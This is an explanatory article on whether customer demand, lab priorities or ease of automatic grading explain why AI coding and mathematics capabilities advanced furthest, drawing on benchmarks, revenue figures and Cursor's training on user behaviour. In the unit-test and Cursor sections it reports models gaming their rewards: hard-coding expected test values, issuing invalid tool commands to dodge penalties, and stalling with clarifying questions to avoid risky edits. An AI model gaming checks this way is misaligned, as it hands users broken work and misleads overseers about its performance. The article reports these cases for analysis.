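# Commercial demand and developer priorities as drivers of which AI capabilities advance

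## What does it mean for demand or developers' priorities to drive AI progress?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on them. Each new version tends to be better at most kinds of work, but some improve more than others, and people usually say coding and mathematics improve fastest. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Andrej Karpathy (2026) said that a leading model could restructure a program of 100,000 lines and yet might advise someone who wanted to wash their car to walk to the car wash because it was only 50 metres away. A system's capability profile is how good it is at each kind of work relative to the others.

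AI models may be better at some kinds of work than others because developers improved what customers would pay for, or what developers wanted for themselves. Another explanation is that some kinds of work are easier to train on, so the same effort produces more improvement. If demand drives progress, then had customers offered their money for tax returns instead of code, models would now be better at tax returns, relative to code, than they are. The fact that models code well and coding products earn a lot doesn't establish this, because models may have become good at coding before the products earned much.

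### From expected revenue to a better model

Suppose a lab (a company that builds leading models) expects accountants to pay for a system that reconciles a firm's books. That expectation affects the model only if managers act on it. The lab hires accountants to write practice tasks and scoring guides, and assigns researchers and computing power to the problem. Its engineers also build or buy an environment, a simulated setting in which a model can attempt the work, such as a copy of an accounting package filled with invented invoices. OpenAI, for instance, bought copies of hundreds of websites, often at about $20,000 each, to train an agent that operates websites for its users, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. The model gets better at bookkeeping only after it has been trained, and it may also improve at related work, which is called spillover.

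Any step in this chain can fail. A lab may see a large market and still give its computing power to something else. It may spend heavily on a field where training hardly works. Bookkeeping may also improve as a by-product of training on code, even though nobody invested in bookkeeping. A revenue figure is therefore evidence of demand, but little evidence that demand directed investment or that investment improved the capability.

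Commercial demand is what customers pay, or what a lab expects them to pay, for AI that does a given kind of work. Developer priorities are broader and include whatever a lab chooses to improve, for revenue or any other reason. A lab can therefore work on a capability that nobody pays for. Karpathy gives the example of chess, which few customers are likely to have asked for. GPT-4 was much better at it than GPT-3.5, and he attributed this to someone at OpenAI deciding to add a large amount of chess data to the training text. How much the data contributed is his inference, since GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways.

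Labs have also had mixed motives for pursuing coding and mathematics. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, says the main reason for the focus on these fields is that a computer can grade the answers. She lists several secondary reasons: coding had already proved lucrative, the companies employ plenty of people who understand it, and success in either field impresses outsiders because both are considered difficult.

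### How a model learns from a unit test

Grading matters so much because of how models are trained. A model first learns to imitate human text. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

For example, a model might be asked to write a function that returns the median, or middle value, of a list of numbers. A unit test, which is a short program that runs the function on cases with known answers, checks that it returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The model makes sixteen attempts, each consisting of written reasoning followed by code. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Twelve return a wrong answer for the list of four numbers, and four pass the test. Each pass scores 1 and each failure scores 0. This score is a verifiable reward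 because an automatic check computes it, without anyone having to read the code.

The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make reasoning and code like those in the four passing attempts more likely and those in the twelve failed attempts less likely. In one common method, the size of the adjustment depends on how far an attempt's score is from the group's average. The average here is 4/16, or 0.25, so each pass counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The process repeats with other tasks, many thousands of times.

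If all sixteen attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling up RL at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a model has to succeed sometimes to learn. He said language models usually can, because they have already learned something about the tasks from the text they were trained on.

However, a unit test checks only whether code produces the expected results. Douglas also described models that discovered what a test was checking and wrote the expected values into their code. Karpathy made a milder complaint in 2026. The code worked, but he often found it bloated, repetitive and awkwardly built, and he guessed that training didn't adequately reward elegance. Customers who pay for working code presumably want readable code too, so this difference is some evidence that progress depended on what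 the tests graded rather than on demand. Karpathy saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing this and thought the labs hadn't done it yet.

### Why the same effort buys more in some fields

Trainability is how much a capability improves for a given investment. In *Verifiability*, a November 2025 post, Karpathy named three conditions for it. It must be possible to restart an attempt from scratch, make many attempts efficiently, and score each one automatically. Writing the median function meets all three, because a computer can reset the attempt, run the test in a fraction of a second and record the result. Karpathy argued that work that doesn't meet these conditions lags, and must improve through generalisation from other training or through weaker methods such as imitation.

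The number of attempts matters because a model learns so little from each one. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers long tasks in which a model generates more than a million tokens (fragments of words) before it learns whether it passed or failed. The model gains less than one bit of information from such an attempt, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. Per unit of computation, that is roughly a millionth of what a model gains from imitating text. A lab that must pay a specialist to mark every attempt will run out of specialists long before the model has learned enough. If the checking is automatic, the main limit is computing power, which the leading labs have been buying in enormous quantities.

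Toner distinguished tasks whose results are easy to check, which suit RL, from questions that have a definite answer. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that must satisfy a set of formal constraints has no single right answer, but software can check many such constraints at once. This makes constrained poems easier to train on than predicting reactions, yet Toner saw little sign of developers concentrating on them, because hardly anyone needs them.

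In spring 2025, Toner asked where else, beyond mathematics and code, a computer can grade answers to hard problems, and how much progress in the automatically graded fields will spill over into the rest. One option for grading is to have another language model judge the answers. This can be used on almost any material, but nothing guarantees that its scores will match what people care about, such as a correct synthesis route or a sound legal analysis. On spillover, Toner pointed to general habits that models seem to pick up from mathematics and code, such as noticing a mistake and going back. She guessed that labs would find automatic grading for some further fields, which make up a small part of what people want from AI, and that smaller hand-made sets of tasks would then be enough for many others.

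Toner could not always tell the two routes apart. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, drew strong reviews, and OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. From outside the company, Toner wasn't sure whether OpenAI had found a way to grade web research at scale or whether earlier training on mathematics and code had left the model needing only a little practice. The same lack of disclosure makes it hard to verify most claims about why a commercial model improved.

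Labs can also make a field more trainable by investing in it. Karpathy said in 2026 that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, some things more easily than others. A lab can pay for a better grader, or for people to break a long task into steps that earn partial credit. Douglas described the decision as a trade-off between using more computing power and paying for people's time. So part of a field's apparent natural advantage may come from earlier investment in it.

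By then Karpathy had widened his account to include economics as well as verifiability. In an April 2026 post on X, Karpathy (2026) wrote that the leading labs choose what to put into their RL training based on revenue and market size. In the talk the post summarised, he shortened this to "verifiable" plus "labs care", and supposed that labs had left many perfectly checkable environments out of training because the skills would be worth too little. He gave no budgets or training records in support, and wrote that he was still not fully satisfied with the explanation. His view is a good hypothesis because he co-founded OpenAI and has considered the question, but it is still an opinion and therefore rather thin evidence.

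### Demand-pull and technology-push

Economists had a version of this argument decades before language models. Some argued that the market determines what people invent (demand-pull), and others that invention goes where science and technique have made it possible (technology-push).

Jacob Schmookler, who wrote of "a chronic tendency of technology to lag behind demand", produced the best-known statistics for demand-pull in the 1960s. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) set out the two premises. The first is that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible and responds to profit. The second is that a larger market attracts more invention, partly because success pays more there and partly because more inventive people run into the problem. Schmookler counted patents on equipment that each of up to 23 American industries would use, over periods between 1936 and 1950.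 Differences in how much the industries invested accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the differences in these patent counts.

He thought knowledge mattered too. Firms in chemicals or electronics produced more inventions per dollar of sales because they had more science to draw on. But he thought that knowledge was adaptable, so demand decided where firms applied it. A lab with a general training method would fit his account very well if the method worked about equally well everywhere. Toner's question about grading gives reason to doubt that it does.

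Nathan Rosenberg attacked the same assumption in the 1970s, arguing that inventions are not equally possible in every industry, whatever buyers would pay. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979), he and David Mowery reviewed the studies that supposedly showed that demand drives innovation, and found many of their conclusions invalid. Most of the studies defined "demand" so loosely that it included other influences, and they did not all address the same question. Some tracked the spread of existing inventions, which Mowery and Rosenberg would not have counted as evidence about invention itself, since buyers obviously affect which existing products succeed. They held that demand and technology were both crucial, and objected to an exclusive focus on either.

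If "demand" is defined so loosely that it covers everything a lab decides to work on, then demand explains every capability, and no evidence could count against the claim that it drives AI progress. This is a good reason to distinguish commercial demand from developer priorities.

Scherer retested the idea on much broader data, using 15,112 patents from 443 large corporations. A team of students read the patents and assigned each to the industries where the invention arose and where it would be used. Scherer still found a link between demand and invention, but a weaker one. Across 245 manufacturing industries, investment by the users accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in equipment patents, while the comparable figures for industrial materials were only 15 to 20 per cent. The closest match was with investment in 1974, roughly when the inventors must have been at work. Scherer thought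 this might be chance, or a sign that companies invent for demand they can see coming. AI labs that spend ahead of revenue would likewise be inventing for demand they expect.

Scherer then asked which industries the inventions came from. An industry's sales alone explained 24 per cent of the variation. When he let the relation between sales and patents differ across seven groups of technologies, the figure rose to 81 per cent. He estimated that an extra million dollars of sales went with about eight times as many patents in electronics as in the mainly mechanical industries he used as a baseline. He had sorted the industries by the richness of their knowledge before running the analysis, so he did not choose the groups to fit the result. Patents are still a crude measure, partly because some industries patent more readily than others. The 81 per cent is also not comparable with the earlier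 54 per cent, which concerns the industries that inventions were made for rather than the industries that made them. He concluded that an adequate account needs both demand and opportunity. *A research retrospective of innovation inception and success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1994) examined eight key studies and still judged the research as a whole inconclusive.

### Three possible explanations of the profile

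Investment may explain why AI is better at some tasks than others. On this view, coding leads because labs spent the most on it, and another field with the same money, training environments and staff would have advanced about as far. AI should then stay weak at tasks that nobody pays for, even if the results are easy to check, and should catch up in fields where results are hard to check once labs invest in them.

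Code and mathematics may instead have advanced fastest because they are easier to train models on. If so, they would have led even if labs had spread their money evenly, because each dollar bought more progress there. Heavy spending on work that can't be scored cheaply and reliably should then produce disappointing results, and a field that is easy to score should advance quickly even with few customers.

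The remaining possibility is that trainability attracts investment, which then widens the gap. Toner's account explains how this could happen. Where grading is automatic, a lab can add computing power and watch the scores rise, which makes further investment attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that progress equals trainability multiplied by investment, and that code is twice as trainable as legal work and receives five times the investment. Code then advances ten times as far. Someone comparing budgets would credit most of the difference to money. But if labs spent more on code only because it responded better to training, its twofold advantage in trainability caused the whole tenfold gap. If they spent more because programmers were eager customers, demand caused most of it. Budgets and capabilities look identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an event that changes what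 customers or labs want without changing the difficulty of training.

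## Have coding and mathematics advanced fastest, or are they only measured most?

Researchers publish far more tests of programming than of most other work, so most of the visible progress would be in programming even if models improved equally quickly at everything. Explaining why coding and mathematics advanced fastest first requires evidence that they improved faster than other capabilities.

### What agent benchmarks cover

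A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. The comparison uses O\*NET, a government database of what people do at work.

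The researchers arranged O\*NET as a tree, in which one path runs from business and financial operations to accountants to preparing adjusting journal entries. They used GPT-5 to list every path each benchmark task involved, so one task could count towards several fields. Since some benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, they sampled tasks in small batches and stopped once new batches added little. In total, GPT-5 classified 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in the pool.

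The paper gives two accounts of how people checked the results. In the main text, two annotators looked at 90 tasks, and agreement on the field was about 91 per cent. In an appendix, three annotators looked at 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-5 in 92 per cent of cases. Some disagreements were hard to avoid, since a task like building a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing. An error rate of nearly one in ten does not undermine a finding of heavy concentration, but it makes very small shares uncertain.

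Computer and mathematical work, mainly programming, dominated the benchmarks, though it accounts for only 7.6 per cent of US employment. Management received 1.4 per cent of the classifications, architecture and engineering 0.7 per cent, and law 0.3 per cent. Yet a language model that sorted the tasks classed most of the work in these fields as digital, with 88 per cent in management, 71 per cent in architecture and engineering, and 70 per cent in law.

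Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience explains the skew better than economic value does, because benchmark designers prefer work that is easy to describe in writing and easy to check. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the mismatch and didn't measure how easy each field is to check. They also measured economic value as salaries multiplied by the number of workers. Employers spend a great deal on managers, but that doesn't mean they want to buy an AI manager. The mismatch is therefore evidence that benchmarks don't follow total wages, but it doesn't show whether they follow demand for AI.

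The study also left out tests that a model can answer in one step. Wang and colleagues note that many fields with few agent benchmarks have plenty of these tests.

### How long a task can models finish?

The best-known evidence of speed comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR measures task length by paying professionals to attempt each task and recording how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success to human time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and, keeping its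 old estimates for the earliest models, got the same doubling time of 196 days.

The measure has since reached its upper limit. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether a model has succeeded. So the series is good evidence that models improved quickly at software, but it can't show whether they improved more slowly at anything else.

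METR looked at other fields in 2025 and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the result as broadly similar doubling rates across nine benchmark domains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an example of how much horizons can differ. The best systems at the time succeeded on little more than 40 per cent of OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. Other systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

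Capabilities that grow at similar rates can easily seem to grow at different rates if they start from different levels. Suppose models can handle four-hour tasks in software and four-minute tasks in another field, and the length of task they can handle doubles every seven months in both. A year later, they can handle tasks of about 13 hours in software and 13 minutes in the other field. Software is still 60 times ahead, and the other field is still nearly three and a half years behind. But many people would conclude that programming had advanced faster, because they had seen models take on more than a full working day of programming while still failing at 15-minute tasks in the other field.

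METR's comparison is the best reason to doubt that coding has advanced unusually fast, but it isn't conclusive. It covered only domains that already had benchmarks, and METR also found that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an algorithm. Fields that are hard to test may well have improved more slowly.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

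Labs routinely quoted SWE-bench Verified scores when they released models, which probably contributed a lot to coding's reputation for fast progress. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 as a checked subset of an earlier one, SWE-bench. It consists of 500 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model must write a fix for each problem, and unit tests determine whether it works. Epoch AI judged that most would take an engineer less than an hour.

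Scores rose very quickly and then slowed sharply. Stanford's AI Index reported a gain of 67.3 percentage points on SWE-bench in one year, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified later took six months to go from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. The slowdown is weak evidence about coding ability, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so even an excellent programmer might have scored only about 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so part of the earlier rise may have come from memorisation.

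OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, a gain of 57 points, compared with six points in six months on the earlier benchmark. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro for flaws too.

Some gains in benchmark scores have little to do with the model. Epoch AI found that the scaffold, the software that gives a model its files and runs its commands, affects the score as much as the model's own ability. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" and warns that it substantially upgraded its own scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026. In March, METR (2026) had project maintainers review fixes that passed the tests, and found that the maintainers would have rejected many of them. Rising pass rates may therefore overstate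 how much models have improved at writing code that a project would accept.

### Why percentages are not speeds

In the year when scores on SWE-bench rose by 67.3 points, scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 48.9. A gain in points depends on how hard the tasks are for the models of the time, so these figures don't establish that coding advanced over a third faster than science. Suppose a new model has three times the old model's odds of success on every task. Its score would be 25 points higher on a benchmark where the old model scored 50 per cent, but only about three points higher where the old model scored 95 per cent.

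In law, the measured rate of progress depends on the benchmark. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the best score on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, rose from about 64 per cent in early 2023 to 89 per cent in October 2026, or roughly seven points a year. On Legal Research Bench, where an answer must pass every check, the best score rose seven points in three months, from 48 per cent in July 2026 to 55 per cent in October. This doesn't mean legal AI began improving four times faster, because the benchmarks have different tasks and scoring rules. The paper warns against comparing them.

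The same answers can receive very different scores depending on how they are marked. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4 per cent with partial credit, but satisfied every item on the marking scheme for only 49.6 per cent of the questions. Across four generations of OpenAI models, scores on the same questions rose by about 23 points in two years, and the gain wasn't confined to numerical problems. A language model marked the answers, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but the gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that only easily checked work improves.

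### Finding a common scale

To compare how fast AI has advanced in different fields, researchers need a unit that means roughly the same thing in each. The obvious candidate is the time a person takes to do a task, although Wang and colleagues object that this mixes the task's difficulty with the person's skill. Researchers could instead use the price a client pays for the work, as the Remote Labor Index does with freelance projects. But prices partly reflect demand, so they are hard to use in testing whether demand drives progress. A third option is to have professionals compare a model's work with a colleague's, as in OpenAI's GDPval, though some professions may have stricter standards than others.

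In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took 12,078 examples of text-based tasks from O\*NET and collected answers from 41 models. Workers with relevant experience estimated how long each task would take a person and gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings. An answer counted as successful if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits.

| Job family | Success rate | Average human time |
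|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Computing had no clear lead in the study, although its tasks were among the longest. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most job families. This counts against the premise that coding has advanced fastest, but the study excluded much of what models do best in software. The models had to answer in at most 700 words and couldn't open files, run a program or fix it after a failed test. The researchers also dropped tasks on which, by GPT-4's estimate, AI would save people less than 10 per cent of their time, so the sample favours work that suits language models.

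Doubling times are also hard to compare across studies, because they depend on how sharply success falls with task length as well as on how fast models improve. Mertens and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, which seems much faster than METR's seven. In their data, each year of progress added 0.411 to the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds), and making a task ten times longer subtracted 0.308. Doubling a task's length therefore subtracted about 0.093, which progress made up in 0.093/0.411 of a year, or 2.7 months. In METR's data, making a task ten times longer subtracts 1.08, so doubling its length subtracts about 0.325. At the same yearly rate of progress, the horizon would take nine and a half months to double.

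A field can have a short doubling time merely because task length makes little difference to success there. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, which rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year between spring 2024 and autumn 2025. That is probably the better measure for comparing fields, provided the same kind of judge applies the same standard in each.

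### Do different kinds of work improve together?

If coding had advanced on its own, models unusually good at coding would often be ordinary at other work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested for such patterns with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlated scores. It used data from a public leaderboard in July 2026, covering 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitated paid professional work or tasks that require tools.

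The scores mostly moved together, with an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks. One factor was enough by the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. It was closely related to release date, so newer models tended to score higher across the benchmarks. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, was grouped with GDPval, while graduate-level science questions fell under another factor. This is only suggestive evidence that coding belongs with other professional work.

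The economic benchmarks had some structure beyond the single factor. When Zhu predicted each one from the other eleven, three factors explained 81 per cent of the variation, slightly more than the 77 per cent explained by a simple average. This advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

However, factor analysis can't show that fields improve equally fast. Zhu rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread, as the method requires. If coding had improved twice as fast as law, and both had improved steadily, their scores would still be perfectly correlated. The correlations also don't show why scores rise together. Training on code may improve performance on other work, or labs may improve many things between releases.

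### How much of the premise survives

Models are probably further ahead in software than in most other work, at least on long tasks where they can use tools and a program can check the result. It is much less certain that they are still improving faster in software. METR found similar growth in other fields, and Mertens and colleagues found similar gains across most jobs. But neither comparison covers long, tool-based work in fields such as law or management.

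The case for mathematics needs other evidence, because O\*NET puts mathematicians in the same job family as programmers and Zhu's twelve benchmarks include no dedicated mathematics test. Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the best models match or exceed people at competition mathematics, but that finding doesn't show whether mathematics has advanced faster than other capabilities.

A higher level of capability also needs a different explanation from faster improvement. Coding could be ahead because it had a head start, even if every field now improves at the same rate. If labs have spent disproportionately on coding and its lead has not grown, then either the extra spending is producing smaller and smaller gains or much of the benefit is spilling over into other work.

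## How does revenue from coding tools feed back into better coding models?

Developers who pay for a coding tool give its maker money and, often, a record of which suggestions they kept. Either could help improve the next model's coding. If this happens at scale, demand explains part of coding's lead over other AI capabilities, even if coding advanced early because code is easy to grade.

### What coding tools earn

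Microsoft's GitHub Copilot was the first widely used AI coding assistant. Cursor is a code editor built around AI, made by a start-up also commonly called Cursor. Anthropic's Claude Code, which began as a side project, and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write, run and debug code with little supervision.

Most of the published revenue figures are run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year. A company that earned $200 million last month has a run rate of $2.4 billion, even if it earned almost nothing before that. Anthropic supplied the Claude Code figures in Ghaffary's *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut*. The Cursor figures appear in International Business Times Australia's *10 Reasons Why SpaceX Spent $60 Billion to Acquire AI Coding Startup* and AI Central's *Access Revoked*. The combined figure for Claude Code and Codex is an estimate from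 *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), an annual report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

| Product | Date | Run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Within six months of its 2025 release | $1 billion | Anthropic, in Ghaffary |
| Claude Code | February 2026 | $2.5 billion | Anthropic, in Ghaffary |
| Cursor | November 2025 | $1 billion | Cursor, in International Business Times Australia |
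| Cursor | June 2026 | Over $2.6 billion | Press reports, in International Business Times Australia |
| Cursor | August 2026 | About $4 billion | AI Central |
| Claude Code and Codex together | September 2026 | $24 billion | Estimate by Menlo Ventures |

Copilot's revenue is harder to estimate. Menlo's previous report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), estimated that businesses spent $2.3 billion on code completion, the kind of tool Copilot started as, but that figure includes spending on Copilot's competitors.

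Coding has also taken a growing share of what businesses spend on AI. Tully and colleagues used a survey of 495 US decision-makers and public information about vendors to estimate that spending on coding tools rose from $550 million in 2024 to $4 billion in 2025, about a fifth of the $19 billion spent on all AI applications. By September 2026, Menlo Ventures put coding spending at $34 billion out of $77.3 billion, or 44 per cent.

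These totals are rough. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compared four well-known figures for 2025 and found a fortyfold range, from Menlo's $37 billion for US businesses to Gartner's $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. Menlo's 2025 total also fell from $37 billion to $33 billion in the later report. The earlier total included $4 billion for training infrastructure, so Menlo probably dropped that category when it began counting only the deployment of AI.

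Payment records are a useful check on surveys because they don't depend on what managers report. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which uses customer data from the business-payments company Ramp, found that engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending it could assign to a department in October 2026. Engineers also buy AI for purposes other than coding, so this figure isn't comparable with Menlo's 44 per cent, but both sources put software well ahead. Ramp also found that engineering spending had fallen from its summer peak, while customer support had risen from 0.8 to 13.3 per cent of the total since June.

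Menlo Ventures attributes the concentration in coding and chatbots to agents' ability to act, learn a workflow and verify the result in those areas. This is the firm's interpretation, which the survey did not measure. If it is right, coding tools sell well for some of the same reasons that coding is easy to train models on, so coding revenue is not a clean measure of demand.

### From revenue to computing power

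Anthropic's accounts show how quickly sales can change what a lab can afford. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. These figures are booked sales of all its products, not run rates. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reported that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew faster, so computing fell from 201 to 55 per cent of revenue, and sales now covered its cost.

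Some of that computing power only serves existing customers, and a lab doesn't have to wait for sales before it trains a model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Revenue probably matters as much for persuading investors and justifying contracts as for paying for training, since a lab must sign those contracts years before it knows what customers will use. A New York Times tally put Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres at up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some are conditional.

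A lab can spend its coding revenue on anything, such as a larger model that is better at nearly everything. This revenue therefore better explains fast progress overall than coding's lead. The feedback loop would explain that lead only if coding customers affected how the lab spends the money or supplied something that other customers don't.

### What developers' use reveals

Heavy use exposes failures that a lab's own tests miss. Ghaffary reported that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it, so even rare problems will turn up quickly. Boris Cherny, who created the tool, said that his team could sometimes resolve a customer's complaint within minutes. Those fixes must mostly be to the software around the model, since correcting the model's behavior takes further training.

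Developers can also switch to another coding tool. Copilot had Microsoft's backing and a head start, but Tully and colleagues say Cursor won a significant share by adding features faster. Cursor also offered models from several labs, so its users could try Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as it came out in 2024, while Copilot depended on Microsoft's choice of partners. Menlo dates the breakout in coding sales to that model, so the improvement in capability may have come before the growth in use.

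Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, takes the opposite view of switching, arguing that companies build their tests and review procedures around a model and would rather extend a contract than retrain a team. Menlo's figures don't settle this. Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs, which let a company's software call a model, rose from 40 to 55 per cent in a year, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 per cent. But in a market growing this fast, shares can change without any customer switching. Google's API revenue would have risen despite its smaller share if API spending had grown more than 2.3-fold, and total spending on AI deployment grew 5.4-fold.

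Individual developers probably switch providers quickly and large companies slowly. Either way, a lab can see that new customers are choosing a competitor, perhaps within weeks of the competitor's release. This gives the lab a strong reason to work on coding, but it can't tell from falling sales what to change in the model.

### How Cursor trains on its users' behaviour

Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of how it uses customers' behaviour to train its models. Its Tab model predicts a developer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they rewarded the model based on whether developers accepted its suggestions. The model was handling over 400 million requests a day, which gave them a large supply of training data.

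Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the developer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. It could give the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Training the model to increase its reward teaches it to show the first and withhold the second. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size.

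The calculation is only valid for suggestions made by the version of the model being trained. After each update, Cursor therefore had to spend 1.5 to 2 hours releasing the new version to users and collecting their reactions before it could update the model again.

The resulting Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. With the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, that means only about 1 per cent more accepted suggestions, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. If Cursor had withheld 21 per cent of the old model's suggestions, and developers would have rejected all of those, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27 per cent. The new model interrupted people less, which is useful, but these figures don't show that it wrote better code.

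Acceptance is also a crude signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A developer who looks away to answer the phone would therefore be counted as rejecting the code.

Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer tasks. It built Composer by further training an open-source model, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, and then specialised it using real usage. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor gathers billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. Cursor then runs tests to check that nothing has become significantly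 worse, and releases the update. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The company reported no margins of error. Even if these figures are accurate, the first two improvements are small, although a company that can release several updates a day might accumulate many of them.

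Simulated coding environments were still the main way of training such models. Jackson and colleagues say RL works so well for coding partly because a computer is much easier to simulate than the physical world a robot moves in. They couldn't simulate the person giving the instructions as well, so they used real customers for that part. So in the best-documented case of user data improving a coding model, the data refined a model that had learned most of its skills elsewhere. This is some evidence that trainability is the larger cause, though Cursor's experience may not match that of labs with more customers and computing power.

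### Why a paying user is not a grader

Training on users' behaviour can reward the wrong thing. Cursor initially discarded any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, such as the one that reads files. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative score. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

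Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users, who want working code, than on a benchmark. But a user may accept a function because it looks right and discover the bug a month later, or never. A unit test might catch that bug immediately, so having more customers wouldn't remove the need for good tests.

The customers who pay the most may provide the least training data, because labs' commercial terms commonly exclude business customers' prompts and code from training unless the customer agrees. In Ramp's data, 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic receive, and Financial Express reported that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers this large can influence a lab by complaining or leaving, even if it never trains on their code.

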